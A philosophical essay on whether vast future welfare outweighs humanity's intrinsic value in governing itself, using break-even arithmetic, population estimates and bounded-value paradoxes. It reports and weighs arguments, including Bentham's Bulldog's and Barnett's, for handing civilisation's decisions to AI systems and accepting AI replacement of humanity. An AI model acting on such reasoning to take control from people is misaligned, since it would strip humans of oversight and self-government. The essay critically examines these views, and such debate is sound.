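# Whether astronomical stakes outweigh the value of humanity deciding its own future

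## What does it mean to value humanity's self-determination for its own sake?

Humanity has self-determination when it makes the main decisions about its own course, such as which laws to live under, which technologies to build, and what to do with the resources within its reach. Until recently, nobody else could make these decisions. The prospect of AI systems more competent than people has given humanity the choice of handing them over, and people disagree about how much would be lost by doing so. Some hold that humanity's deciding for itself is valuable in its own right, so that giving it up would be a real loss even if life went better afterwards. One objection appeals to the size of the future. If the welfare of everyone who will ever live is at stake, then even a modest improvement in it outweighs the value of humans being in charge. Judging that objection requires an account of what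 this value is. Political philosophers have long debated a smaller version of the problem, whether democracy is valuable only for its results, and most of the useful ideas come from that debate.

Suppose an AI system would govern better than humans by every measure of welfare. Under its direction, people would live longer, suffer less and have more interesting work. It is reliably benevolent and will stay that way, and everybody knows this. Humanity can now choose a handoff, a transfer of most high-stakes decisions from humans to AI systems. Some people accept all of this and still object. They must think that it matters who decides, because the case rules out any worry that the AI will blunder or turn on its subjects.

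People who value humanity's self-determination for its own sake care about procedural value, which is the value of the right people making a decision, or making it in the right way, apart from how good the result is. Outcome value is the value of what results, here mainly the total welfare of everyone who ever lives. In the case described, an AI-directed future, in which AI systems make the main decisions (however well), has more outcome value but less procedural value than a self-directed future, in which humanity makes them.

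### Hammers and paintings

Some reasons for keeping humans in charge are not procedural in this sense. In *Is Democracy Like a Hammer, a Painting, or a Person?* (Bleeding Heart Libertarians, 2016), the philosopher Jason Brennan uses everyday objects to illustrate different kinds of value. A hammer has instrumental value because it pounds in nails, and nobody insists on using one when another tool works better. People value a painting for what it symbolises. Lovett and Zuehl, in *The Possibility of Democratic Autonomy*, use "intrinsic value" to mean any value that does not reduce to a thing's causal effects.

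Many familiar arguments for democracy value it for its effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Democracy* includes Amartya Sen's argument that no substantial famine has ever occurred in an independent democracy with a relatively free press, and John Stuart Mill's that sharing power forces those who govern to consider more people's interests. Mill also thought that taking part in politics makes people more active and thoughtful, but this is also an effect, and the argument would fail if something else produced it. These arguments don't help the person who objects to the benevolent AI, because the AI prevents famines too.

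Lovett and Zuehl think that deciding things together is good for the people who do it. If so, that good is arguably part of their welfare, and "better by every measure of welfare" already includes it. So that it isn't counted twice, "welfare" here excludes whatever good people get from being the ones who decide, which is treated as a procedural good instead.

### Where the value might lie

The usual evidence that self-determination is valuable for its own sake comes from imaginary cases. In *Democratic Autonomy and the Shortcomings of Citizens*, Lovett (2020) describes a competent, benevolent dictator who takes a country from poverty to wealth in a generation. Lovett thinks something is still missing there. Something also seems to be missing in his second country, where everyone has a vote but voters know nothing and believe what their political leaders tell them. The leaders happen to be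 benevolent technocrats, and whoever wins carries out the best policies. Lovett and Zuehl give a case closer to AI, in which a society considers replacing its legislature with an algorithm, written by a reliable deity, that takes in current social conditions and puts out perfectly just laws. They accept that a society as unjust as the present one has weighty reasons to make the switch, and claim only that people would lose something by it.

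Lovett and Zuehl call what people would lose joint authorship. They think having a career one chose adds value beyond the career's own merits, because one's life is then partly one's own work. They use the idea of joint intentions to extend this to politics. A group has a joint intention to do something when each member aims at their doing it together, when each has a plan for contributing and the plans fit, and when most members would do their part if and only if they expected enough of the others to do theirs. Two residents who decide together to paint their house blue, and then paint different sides of it, jointly author its colour. Citizens of a democracy can jointly author their laws in the same way. The result has to come from the people's own intentions in the right way, so liking it is not enough, and Lovett and Zuehl doubt that people author anything when a third party constantly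 arranges the world to suit them. A benevolent AI that gave humanity exactly what it wanted would be such a third party.

An obvious objection is that a citizen doesn't decide anything; she only has a say. Lovett and Zuehl distinguish two versions of this. The first is that her vote doesn't cause the result, because one vote almost never decides an election. They answer that a vote can contribute to a result that would have happened without it. The second is that she doesn't control the state. They concede this, but reply that no member of a jazz quartet controls the performance either, and the players are still its authors. This answer seems fair for a quartet but weaker for a whole species, most of whose members share no plan for the long-run future. Lovett and Zuehl themselves say that the apathetic and the ill-informed miss out on much of the good. (Whether each person's share shrinks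 in a huge population is a separate problem.) In a handoff, humanity might therefore lose mostly authorship it could one day have had, rather than authorship it has now.

Kolodny (2014), in *Rule Over None II*, denies that the point of democracy is autonomy or self-government. He appeals instead to equal standing, and objects to having a king because it makes everyone else an inferior. Arneson (2019), in *Reconsidering Nondemocratic Political Regimes*, summarises the relations that worry Kolodny as those in which some people have greater power or authority than others, or attract more of the consideration that everyone should get equally. Kolodny (2023) later put the idea in terms of claims against inferiority, so that no one stands above or below anyone else. Arneson points out that Kolodny's demand for equal influence is satisfied even when no one has any influence. If a random process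 that no citizen controlled settled every political question, nobody would be anybody's inferior. Humans under a benevolent AI would be equal to one another in the same way, so Kolodny's ideal gives a reason to reject the AI-directed future only if the AI itself counts as somebody who stands above them.

A third account, which Philip Pettit has developed, values self-determination as freedom from another's power. For Pettit, a person is unfree if someone could interfere with her basic choices, even if they never do. Arneson discusses a troll who lives under a bridge and could stop people from crossing, but is firmly disposed not to, as everyone knows. By Pettit's standard the troll still dominates them, and a benevolent AI with the power to interfere in human choices would dominate humanity in the same way. Arneson finds this verdict odd because the people crossing can look the troll in the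 eye without fear or deference, which is Pettit's own test of a free citizen. He also imagines an undemocratic state that is as reliably restrained as the troll and ends bullying among private people. He argues that someone who wants to reduce domination overall should prefer such a state. If he is right, concern for this kind of freedom could even favour handing control to the AI.

Lovett and Zuehl object that only agents can coerce, so an algorithm put in charge would coerce nobody, yet we still seem to lose something by installing it. Accounts based on equal standing or freedom from another's power can explain that loss only if an agent is in charge. If a governing AI is more like a very good constitution than a king, joint authorship is the only one of these accounts that explains the loss.

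### The instrumentalist denial

Richard Arneson thinks there is no loss to explain. *Democracy is not intrinsically just* (Arneson 2004) starts from Brecht's play *The Caucasian Chalk Circle*, in which a character says that things belong to the people who are good for them. Arneson takes the same view of political power: a person has a moral right to it exactly to the extent that her having it leads to the best consequences overall. He thinks being born into a modern society no more gives someone a right to an equal say than noble birth gives someone a right to rule. He was not writing about AI, but his argument extends easily to the claim that being born human gives nobody such a right either.

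According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the principle behind this is that political power is always power over other people, and only those people's interests or rights can justify it. Arneson illustrates it with five strangers in danger high on a mountain, who must rope themselves together to get down. Three are experienced mountaineers. The other two know nothing about mountains and ask for an equal vote on the route. Arneson sides with the three, even when they impose their decision by force. If high stakes outweigh a weak right to a vote here, he argues, they would outweigh it in politics too. He sees no such right even when the danger is only broken bones or an extra night in the cold. He doesn't think this is paternalism, because the novices' mistakes would endanger the others. That point applies quite well to a handoff, because many of the people today's decisions will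 affect do not exist yet and have no say in them.

The main reply to Arneson is the deity's algorithm. If only results mattered, nothing would be lost by replacing the legislature with the algorithm, yet something seems to be lost. Lovett and Zuehl report that some philosophers find the case too fantastic to judge, and a sceptic could add that people who try to imagine a benevolent dictator have trouble not imagining a typical one. Lovett and Zuehl respond with an example from ordinary politics. People complain about the dead hand of the past when an old constitution constrains a living majority, even though the people who wrote it are dead and have power over no one. They note that Kolodny attributes the problem with such constitutions to their bad effects. That explanation is hard to rule out for real constitutions.

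Both sides trade intuitions, but the intuitions are compatible. A person can accept that the competent should sometimes rule, as the mountaineer example suggests, and also that something of value is lost when they do, as the algorithm example suggests. She would still need to know how much is lost, which neither example settles.

### Which powers humanity could lose

"Losing control" can mean several things. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes power over people from the power to do things oneself. The first is roughly the ability to get people to do what they otherwise wouldn't, and the second is the ability to do a broad range of things. Power over people does not necessarily disempower them. An honourable basketball coach, for example, decides how each player trains and where each plays, with the team's consent and for its benefit. Bales calls illegitimate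 power over people domination. Incapacitation is the loss of people's power to make good lives for themselves, including the power to get food and shelter and to form friendships. Disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

Bales mostly assumes AI systems that don't care about human flourishing, and he doesn't address whether every kind of disempowerment is bad. A benevolent AI would not cause incapacitation, and people may well gain power to live as they like. Domination is debatable because it depends on what makes power illegitimate and on whether unused power counts. Disenfranchisement is certain if the handoff is complete. But the term excludes a world run on the whims of one human dictator, since a human would still be deciding, so it doesn't capture the concerns of people who value joint authorship or equal standing.

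Humanity might also choose the handoff by vote. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many theorists think that a political community can exercise its right of self-determination by setting up undemocratic institutions, so the vote could itself be an act of self-determination. In *Democracy Counts*, Estlund (2012) holds that people who authorise someone to decide for them keep their sovereignty if they can revoke the authorisation, but alienate it if they cannot. Democracy, for Estlund, requires that nobody be able to alienate it, but is compatible with a regent, a single elected official who legislates within constitutional limits. An AI that humanity could dismiss would resemble such a regent, and the objection to a handoff is strongest where dismissal is impossible. A right of dismissal can also become ineffective even if nobody abolishes it. Bales mentions the possibility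 that AI makes the world so complex that people struggle to understand it or to shape what happens.

### Values, constraints and ceilings

If self-determination matters for its own sake, it can be treated either as a value to promote or as a side constraint. A value to promote is like health or knowledge. More of it is better, and one may give some up to get more of it elsewhere or to get enough of something else. A side constraint, in Robert Nozick's term, is a limit on what one may do in pursuit of any goal. Slavery shows the difference. Someone whose only aim was to minimise the number of slaves would enslave one person to prevent two enslavements elsewhere. Arneson observes that Kolodny's egalitarianism would not support this, and hardly anyone would endorse it.

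Someone who simply promotes self-determination might take control of its affairs away from one generation to secure it for ten later ones. Someone who treats self-determination as a constraint would refuse, and would also refuse to do it for a gain in welfare, at least up to some point. On this view it matters who is acting, because a constraint against taking control away from people does not obviously forbid them to give it away.

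If self-determination is a value to promote, its size matters. A value is bounded if no increase in resources or population can raise it above some ceiling. Suppose, for illustration, that self-government among *n* people is worth 100 × *n*/(*n* + 1) units. It would be worth about 67 units among two people, 99 among ninety-nine, and still less than 100 among a trillion. Total welfare, as ordinarily added up, has no such ceiling, so doubling the number of equally happy people doubles the total.

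Expected value is a way of comparing options whose results are uncertain. An option's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible results, each multiplied by its probability. A one-in-ten chance of 2,000 units, with nothing otherwise, has an expected value of 200, so a person who goes by expected value prefers it to 100 units for certain. A one-in-ten-thousand chance of 2 million units has the same expected value, so she considers it just as good as the first gamble.

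## How do cosmic stakes appear to outweigh self-determination?

Self-determination can have great value and still count for little against enough welfare. If its value has a ceiling and total welfare has none, the comparison depends on how many beings will ever live. The objection from the size of the future runs as follows:

1. The procedural value of a self-directed future is bounded.
2. Outcome value grows with resources, because more resources support more beings, and the universe holds enormous resources.
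3. Procedural value and outcome value belong on one scale, so enough of one makes up for losing the other.
4. Average welfare would be higher in an AI-directed future than in a self-directed one.
5. So the AI-directed future is better overall.
6. So humanity ought to choose the AI-directed future.

The argument works even if resources are finite, as long as they can support so many beings that the total gain in welfare exceeds the value of self-determination.

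The last step moves from what is better to what one ought to do. It needs a further principle, because a side constraint could rule out the better option. In *The scope of longtermism*, Thorstad separates axiological claims, about how good the options are, from deontic claims, about what one should do. Longtermists hold that in many decisions the best option is the one that is best for the long-term future. Thorstad notes that they usually argue first that an option is best and then infer that one should take it, often on the ground that a duty to bring about enough good overrides other duties.

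### The break-even gap

Suppose that N beings will live in either future. Let w be their average welfare in the self-directed future, in units where 1 is a good life, and let P be the procedural value of self-determination in the same units. The self-directed future is then worth Nw + P. In the AI-directed future, average welfare is higher by a fraction g, the welfare gap, and the procedural value is gone. That future is worth N(1 + g)w, or Nw + gNw. Since Nw appears on both sides, it cancels, and the AI-directed future is better exactly when

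gNw > P.

Dividing by Nw gives the break-even gap, at which the gain in welfare exactly cancels the loss of self-determination:

g* = P/(Nw).

Suppose that self-determination is worth as much as 10¹⁰ (ten billion) good lives, which is more than the number of people now alive, that 10³⁰ beings will live, and that w is 1. The break-even gap is then 10¹⁰/10³⁰, or 10⁻²⁰. If a good life lasts a hundred years, an AI could make up for the loss of self-determination by giving each being about thirty trillionths of a second more of good life.

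On the same valuation, if only 10¹⁰ beings were ever going to live, the break-even gap would be 1, so the AI would have to double everyone's welfare. A person could therefore turn down a 90 per cent increase in welfare on Earth to keep self-determination. The same valuation would commit her to giving up self-determination across the universe for an improvement nobody could notice.

The argument needs the welfare gap to persist as the population grows. Suppose an AI's only advantage is curing the diseases of the ten billion people alive when it takes over, and human scientists would have found the same cures a generation later. The total gain is then fixed, so adding more beings shrinks the average gap g in proportion and leaves gNw unchanged however large N becomes. The premise that welfare would be higher under AI direction must therefore mean that the AI keeps improving lives for nearly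 as long as there are lives.

The formula also assumes equal populations. If AI direction would support more or fewer beings, one instead checks whether the difference between the two welfare totals exceeds P.

### How many beings there might be

The figure of 10³⁰ is a stipulation, and some published estimates are far higher and others far lower. One of the best known comes from *Astronomical Waste*, a 2003 essay by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, reports that Bostrom estimated a civilisation spread across the cosmos could support far more than 10²³ human lives.

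In *How big is the cosmic endowment*, a passage from his book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) arrives at a much larger number. He imagines probes that travel at 50 to 99 per cent of the speed of light and reach as many stars as they can before the expansion of the universe puts the rest out of reach. Around each star, the settlers build a Dyson sphere, a system of solar collectors that captures most of the star's output, and use the energy to run computers. *Superintelligence 8*, a summary of one of the book's chapters, multiplies the computing power per star by the number of stars and by how long a typical star shines, and gives a total of at least about 10⁸⁵ operations. If simulating a human brain for a hundred years takes about 10²⁷ operations, as these figures imply, that is enough for 10⁵⁸ lives. Bostrom assumes that no other civilisation is in the way, and that a simulated person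 can live a rich and happy life.

The 10⁵⁸ lives are a possibility, but one might reasonably expect fewer, since humanity may never spread so far. Allowing for that chance, Newberry (2021), in *How many lives does the future hold?*, puts the expected number at around 10³⁰, or 10²⁸ for someone extremely pessimistic about expansion into space. Thorstad cites estimates of the expected number from 10¹³ to 10⁵⁵, and adds that other threats to humanity's survival might reduce them substantially.

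The table keeps self-determination at 10¹⁰ good lives and average welfare at 1.

| Number of beings | Where the number comes from | Break-even gap |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁰ | Roughly the people alive today | 1 |
| 10¹³ | Low end of the range in Thorstad | 10⁻³ |
| 10²³ | *Astronomical Waste*, as Barnett reports it | 10⁻¹³ |
| 10³⁰ | Stipulated, and close to Newberry | 10⁻²⁰ |
| 10⁵⁸ | *Superintelligence* | 10⁻⁴⁸ |

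At the low end of Thorstad's range, an AI would have to raise welfare by 0.1 per cent to outweigh self-determination. That is no longer an absurdly small gain, but anyone who expects AI to govern much better than people do would still expect it to achieve that. Valuing self-determination more highly makes little difference either. It would have to be worth 10²⁸ good lives just to equal a 1 per cent gain among 10³⁰ beings, so even a millionfold increase in P would not change the verdict.

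### When the gain is only probable

Nobody knows whether an AI would do better. Suppose AI direction has a probability p of raising welfare by the fraction g, and otherwise makes no difference. The expected gain is pgNw, so a person who goes by expected value prefers the handoff when p is greater than g*/g. With 10³⁰ beings and a possible gain of 1 per cent, any probability above 10⁻¹⁸ is enough, and one chance in a billion is a billion times that threshold.

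AI direction might also lower welfare, so it is too generous to assume that the AI either helps or makes no difference. If it might lower welfare by a fraction h, with probability q, the expected gain is (pg − qh)Nw. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that welfare rises by a tenth and a 40 per cent chance that it falls by a fifth. Then pg is 0.06 and qh is 0.08, so the handoff has an expected loss of 2 × 10²⁸ good lives. To judge the handoff, one therefore has to compare a small chance of an enormous benefit with the chance of an enormous harm.

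Thorstad calls an option "swamping" if its expected long-term benefits exceed in magnitude the expected short-term effects of any option. His example is the Space Guard Survey, an American programme that spent $70 million looking for dangerous asteroids. Its main benefit may have been to the future generations who would never live if an asteroid wiped humanity out. A handoff differs slightly, because the loss of self-determination could last as long as the gain in welfare, but the idea still applies. The expected gain in welfare swamps procedural value when it is so much larger than P that P cannot affect the verdict.

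### Digital minds and the value of a vote

*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) gives a version of the argument that puts no number on self-determination. The blogger Matthew Adelstein wrote it under that pen name while visiting the research organisation Forethought. He favours a handoff only to AIs that have shown they are aligned, wise and willing to revise their values. He also finds it plausible that democratic participation has only instrumental value, in which case there is no loss to outweigh. The numerical argument is for readers who think participation is valuable in itself.

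He starts with an estimate, which he attributes to Bostrom, that there could be a quadrillion times more digital minds (conscious beings that run on computers) than humans, though he warns against taking the number too literally. He then assumes that AIs are more likely than humans to count the interests of digital minds. He concludes that a handoff would in expectation greatly benefit at least billions of beings for every human it disenfranchised. He thinks this is plainly worth it, just as it would have been worth disenfranchising one person to prevent a global war that would have wiped out a continent.

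Bostrom's passage gives totals of lives and doesn't state the ratio of a quadrillion to one. With 10⁵⁸ digital lives, a ratio of a quadrillion (10¹⁵) to one implies 10⁴³ human lives. The comparison is presumably with a future in which humans fill enormous numbers of artificial space habitats, which Bostrom also discusses. Compared with the people alive today, the ratio would be about 10⁴⁸ to one. This imprecision doesn't weaken the argument, which needs a ratio of only billions to one. A quadrillion is a million times a billion, so the argument would still hold if there were only a one-in-a-million chance that the handoff makes the difference to digital minds.

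The comparison with the war is less secure, because taking away one person's vote leaves everybody else governing themselves, while a complete handoff ends self-government. If Lovett and Zuehl are right that the value lies in joint authorship, it comes from something people do together, so the loss to all voters may not equal one voter's loss multiplied by the number of voters. A closer comparison would be a war that humanity could prevent only by giving up self-government for good. Many people would still make that trade if the war were terrible enough, but they would find the choice harder than the one Bentham's Bulldog describes.

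A war also kills people who already exist. Part of the benefit to digital minds is similar, since humans might create vast numbers of them and mistreat them, and a handoff that prevented this would spare actual victims. But Bentham's Bulldog also suggests that AIs might use the resources of space to create as many happy digital minds as possible, and failing to create someone is not much like killing her. Person-affecting views hold that there is no moral reason to create extra happy people, so on these views this part of the benefit may disappear. He replies that many versions of these views would still favour creating the new minds if they were psychologically continuous with existing people.

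The argument depends mostly on the assumption that AIs would treat digital minds better than humans would. Bentham's Bulldog supports this assumption by pointing to humanity's record. Nearly every past society oppressed some group for a reason that now looks irrelevant. Almost all sentient beings are wild animals, and human decisions mostly ignore them, largely because people have never thought about them. He doesn't expect good advice from AIs to fix this. People who conclude that eating meat is wrong rarely change what they do, and the errors that survive good advice will tend to be the ones people least want to correct. He thinks letting humans overrule a wise AI would be like letting a beginner veto Magnus Carlsen's chess moves.

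This is fairly good evidence that humans would neglect digital minds, and much weaker evidence that AIs wouldn't. To support the claim about AIs, he relies on the idea that developers could in principle make AIs as virtuous as they like, and on his conditions for a handoff, which rule out AIs of the wrong character. Those conditions make the claim close to true by definition. The argument therefore supports handing off to AIs that would treat digital minds well, but doesn't show that anyone can build or recognise such AIs.

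The chess comparison also works only if everyone agrees on what counts as winning. Bentham's Bulldog himself gives an example of how much reasonable moral views can differ. Under totalism, the value of a population depends only on its total welfare, while under critical-level theories, an extra happy life is good only if its welfare exceeds a certain level. By totalist standards, the ideal world of a critical-level theory might have about 1 per cent of the value it could have had, and the ideal totalist world might be actively bad by critical-level standards. An AI that reflected carefully but settled on the wrong theory could therefore make the welfare gap, or whatever the right measure is, hugely negative. So could an AI that created what Bostrom has called "a Disneyland without children" by filling the galaxies with computers that it believed were happy but that felt nothing.

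Bentham's Bulldog thinks humans would probably do worse still. He guesses that a future run on a compromise between reasonable moral views would have less than a tenth of the value of the best possible future, and that a future not optimised for any set of moral values would have less than a tenth of the value of the compromise. But if AI direction multiplied value by ten, the size of the universe would hardly matter. Suppose self-determination is worth as much as ten billion good lives. On a planet of ten billion people, doubling everyone's welfare would be enough to match that, so a tenfold increase would outweigh it. The size of the universe matters mainly to people who expect a small gain from AI direction, and they have to be more confident that it is a gain at all.

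### The same arithmetic in favour of human control

If welfare were instead 1 per cent lower under AI direction, a self-directed future with 10³⁰ beings would be better by 10²⁸ good lives because of welfare and another 10¹⁰ because of self-determination. Leaving out self-determination changes that advantage by only one part in 10¹⁸. So a person who expects AI systems to govern badly can use the same arithmetic to justify almost any sacrifice to keep humans in control, without relying on the value of self-determination. Self-determination would change the verdict only if welfare were higher under AI direction by a fraction between zero and 10⁻²⁰.

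Adding up welfare may favor keeping humans in charge, but only as long as humans are better than AI at producing it. A good enough AI would reverse the conclusion, which is awkward for people who want humans in charge for its own sake.

The same arithmetic applies equally to values that have nothing to do with procedure. If the lives of everyone now on Earth replace self-determination in the formula, a future in which an AI killed them all counts as better, provided that later beings are better off by one part in 10²⁰. Bentham's Bulldog doesn't draw this conclusion, and a future can be better without anyone being permitted to bring it about. Still, the example gives people who have no view about democracy a reason to suspect one of the premises. A defender of the objection could answer that adding up welfare across the cosmos has strange results for every value, so the problem isn't specific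 to self-determination.

### Would AI successors preserve most of the value?

Self-determination would matter again if the two futures contained almost exactly the same welfare. Barnett's case against slowing down AI implies something close to this. In his view, Bostrom's reasoning about extinction works for an asteroid, which could leave nobody to settle the universe. But AI systems that destroyed humanity would presumably survive, build their own civilisation and perhaps spread through space in humanity's place. Barnett calls this a catastrophe of replacement. He says it would be an absolute disaster for the eight billion people alive, but not an astronomical one, so one has to weigh it against the lives that faster medical progress would save. He thinks people who expect AIs to lack moral value are confused about consciousness. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, he had also called it largely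 arbitrary, from an impartial point of view, to privilege human values over AI values.

In a comment on Barnett's post, a reader called Denkenberger replied that the argument works only if the two futures are equally valuable to within one part in a billion, or far less. The formula for the break-even gap supports this. If P is eight billion lives and N is 10²³, the values of the two futures must match to within about one part in twelve trillion. If successors preserved 99 per cent of the value, the loss would still be equivalent to 10²¹ lives.

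Denkenberger considers so close a match extremely unlikely, and he is surely right about the actual values of the futures. Their expected values could still be equal, because someone with no idea which future is better might think a large difference equally likely in either direction. Self-determination could then decide between them, but only in that narrow case, since the slightest reason to favour one future would produce an expected difference well above one part in 10²⁰.

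Barnett replied that preventing an AI takeover today would only delay the loss of human control, presumably by a very brief period on an astronomical scale, rather than secure control for billions of years. Denkenberger agreed that humanity will probably lose control eventually, but pointed out that Barnett had treated this as certain. Even if the probability were 99.9999999 per cent, the remaining one-in-a-billion chance of keeping control would leave the stakes astronomical. With 10³⁰ beings and a 1 per cent difference in welfare, that chance is worth 10¹⁹ good lives.

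This rejoinder succeeds if the chance is really that large. But Thorstad thinks that most actions have no large, lasting effect, and that the probability of a long-term effect often falls faster than its size grows. Suppose an action's long-term effects follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on zero, with a standard deviation of ten lives saved. The probability of saving more than fifty lives is then below one in a million, and astronomically large effects add almost nothing to the expected value. Thorstad doesn't claim that this distribution is always the right one, and a change in who governs civilisation seems more likely than most actions to have lasting effects. Still, declining to call the probability zero doesn't show that it is as high as one in a billion.

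Barnett's point about delay applies to a voluntary handoff too, because N should include only the beings whose welfare depends on the choice. Bentham's Bulldog thinks humans are unlikely to remain in charge in the distant future whatever we do now, since AIs will be so much more capable. Suppose that equally good AIs will take control within a thousand years anyway, and that ten billion people live in each century until then. The choice then affects 10¹¹ lives instead of 10³⁰. To make up for self-determination worth 10¹⁰ good lives, the AI would have to raise welfare by 10 per cent. (A thousand years of self-determination may be worth less than that, in which case a smaller increase would be enough.) The choice again affects 10³⁰ lives if handing over now changes which AIs end up in charge. Bentham's Bulldog worries that control could pass to profit-maximising AIs with no moral aims. But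 the choice is then between two futures directed by AIs, and humanity eventually loses its self-determination in both.

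## Is procedural value limited while outcome value is not?

The objection depends on procedural value being limited and outcome value being unlimited, so it requires a reason for treating the two differently. It is hard to base that reason on ordinary intuition, because people tend to think of both as limited.

### How self-governing can humanity be?

Control comes in degrees. A colony whose governor can veto its laws governs itself less than one whose governor only attends ceremonies. But once a community makes all the main decisions about its own course, its control is complete, and acquiring another galaxy doesn't make it more self-governing. India has more than 1.4 billion people and Liechtenstein about 40,000, but nobody thinks that Indians govern themselves more fully because their country is larger. The same seems true of Lovett and Zuehl's joint authorship, since a long novel is no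 more its author's own work than a short one.

This shows that control has a maximum degree, but it doesn't quite show that the value of control has a maximum, because full control of something important may be worth more than full control of something trivial. A person who can't choose her career has lost more than one who can't choose what to wear. A civilisation of a billion galaxies makes weightier decisions than a single planet, so perhaps its self-government is worth more. However, those decisions are weightier largely because more welfare depends on them, and outcome value already includes that welfare.

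Self-government might also be worth more the longer it lasts. Suppose that each century of it is worth 10¹⁰ good lives and that it lasts a trillion years. That makes 10²⁰ good lives in all, and with 10³⁰ beings the break-even gap is still only 10⁻¹⁰. Duration alone therefore doesn't rescue self-determination. (Whether its value grows with the number of people who share in it is a separate matter, and losing India's democracy does seem worse than losing Liechtenstein's.)

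### How good can an outcome be?

In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) describe a future they call common-sense utopia. A hundred billion people are alive at any time, all wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. War is over, nature has recovered, and animals and digital beings hardly suffer. The civilisation stays within the solar system. Most people would probably call this nearly as good as things could get.

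If value is proportional to resources, even an ideal society that filled the Milky Way would achieve only one 20-billionth of the possible value, because about 20 billion galaxies are within reach. Someone who accepts this should give up a guaranteed common-sense utopia for a 0.001 per cent chance of a near-best future and a 99.999 per cent chance of extinction. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that this can seem fanatical, and that it gives people a motive for holding that value has an upper limit. MacAskill has also said he finds milder gambles problematic, such as accepting a 90 per cent chance of extinction for a 10 per cent chance of a common-sense utopia twenty times the size.

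These intuitions may come from a failure to picture large numbers. A person who imagines a hundred billion happy lives, and then a hundred billion galaxies full of them, probably has much the same picture in her head both times. Probably the best reason for treating welfare and self-government differently is that every extra happy life is good for the person living it. Anyone who says that the trillionth life adds less than the first therefore has to explain why that person counts for less. Nobody is treated as counting for less if an extra galaxy doesn't make self-government any fuller.

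A stronger argument for a ceiling on outcome value comes from gambles. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine that God gives a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth ten years, which works with probability 0.999. He keeps offering swaps, each of which multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Every swap looks good, but after 50,000 of them the ticket has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and the person dies that night.

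Beckstead and Thomas show that any theory of such gambles must have one of three unpleasant features. It may be reckless, so that any probability of a prize, however small, is better than a sure thing if the prize is big enough. It may be timid, so that at some point no increase in the prize makes up for a tiny drop in its probability. Or it may deny that when A is better than B, and B is better than C, A is better than C. Suppose a theory isn't timid. A big enough increase in the prize then always makes up for a slight drop in its probability, and enough slight drops take the probability from certainty to almost nothing. Each gamble in this sequence is better than the one before. If it follows that the last gamble is better than the sure thing, the theory is reckless.

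For people who maximise expected value, being timid about a good means putting a ceiling on its value. Without a ceiling, for any probability p, some prize is more than 1/p times as good as the sure thing, so a probability p of getting it has the higher expected value. With a ceiling of, say, a trillion good lives, the value of ten trillion good lives could be so close to the ceiling that a 99.9 per cent chance of any larger number would be worse than getting ten trillion for certain. A ceiling also invalidates the earlier calculation in which a probability of just over 10⁻¹⁸ was enough to justify a handoff.

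But Beckstead and Thomas think timidity has serious problems. Suppose a rescue has a one-in-ten chance of saving 1,000 lives. A first change would let it save 10,000, except that one time in a hundred it would malfunction and save only 999. A second would let it save 100,000, or 998 if it malfunctions. After a thousand such changes, there is a 9.9 per cent chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ lives, and a malfunction saves nobody. Each change seems like an obvious improvement, yet a timid theory can imply that the final gamble is no better than the original. Recklessness has serious problems too, because it conflicts with some very plausible principles for comparing gambles, and it ranks any chance of an infinite prize, however small, above any guaranteed finite one.

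Some versions of expected utility theory require utility to have an upper limit. In this theory, people maximise expected utility, where utility is a number that is higher for better outcomes but need not be proportional to how good they are. Suppose someone tosses a coin until it lands heads, and the prize is two good lives if that takes one toss, four if it takes two, eight if it takes three, and so on. Each possible number of tosses adds one life to the expected number of lives, which is therefore infinite. If utility is the number of good lives, the gamble counts as better than every result it could have. The most natural extension of the theory's axioms to gambles with infinitely many outcomes rules this out by requiring utility to be bounded.

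A ceiling on utility doesn't necessarily protect self-determination, though. Beckstead and Thomas point out that utility can have a ceiling even when value has none, in which case the person is very averse to risk. Suppose both futures are certain and utility rises with the total, Nw + P, however slowly. The future with the larger total then has the higher utility, and with 10³⁰ beings and any noticeable welfare gap, that is the AI-directed one. To protect self-determination, the ceiling has to apply to welfare alone, before P is added, and the paradoxes about gambles give no reason to put it there.

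Physics also limits the value of outcomes, but the limit is far too high to matter. *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?* (Sandberg and Manheim 2021) argues that the value at stake in any decision is finite unless current physics is wrong in fairly fundamental ways. Growth of 2 per cent a year for 100,000 years would multiply the world's output by 10⁸⁶⁰, but the speed of light would keep humanity inside the Milky Way for all that time. Turning the galaxy's entire mass into people, ignoring their need for air and food, would produce about 4 × 10⁴⁰ of them, forty billion times the 10³⁰ beings assumed in the arithmetic so far. In any case, a limit on the number of lives doesn't reduce the value of each one.

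### How low must the ceiling be?

A worked example shows how much depends on the height of the ceiling. Suppose that outcome value is

V = B(1 − exp(−Nw/K)).

Here Nw is total welfare, B is the ceiling, and K determines how much welfare is needed to approach the ceiling. When Nw equals K, V is about 63 per cent of B, and when Nw is ten times K, V is within 0.005 per cent of B. Setting B equal to K makes each of the first lives worth almost exactly one unit, as it would be with no ceiling, so P can stay on the same scale.

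N stays at 10³⁰, w at 1 and P at 10¹⁰, and the welfare gap is 0.1. If B and K are both 10¹², both futures are practically at the ceiling, and the difference between their outcome values has more than 10¹⁷ zeros after the decimal point before the first nonzero digit. P is far larger than this, so the self-directed future is better. If B and K are both 10³⁰, the self-directed future has an outcome value of about 0.632B and the AI-directed future about 0.667B. The difference is 0.035B, or 3.5 × 10²⁸ good lives, which is far larger than P, so the AI-directed future is better.

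| Ceiling (B = K) | Extra outcome value of the AI-directed future | Better future overall |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹² | Practically zero | Self-directed |
| 10²⁸ | Less than 10⁻¹⁵ | Self-directed |
| 10²⁹ | 2.9 × 10²⁴ | AI-directed |
| 10³⁰ | 3.5 × 10²⁸ | AI-directed |
| 10³⁴ | About 10²⁹ | AI-directed |

The verdict changes at a ceiling of about 2.4 × 10²⁸, so the ceiling can be astronomically high and still protect self-determination, as long as humanity gets well past it. This threshold depends on how quickly value levels off. If V is instead B × Nw/(Nw + K), which approaches its ceiling more gradually, the verdict changes at about 3 × 10²⁰.

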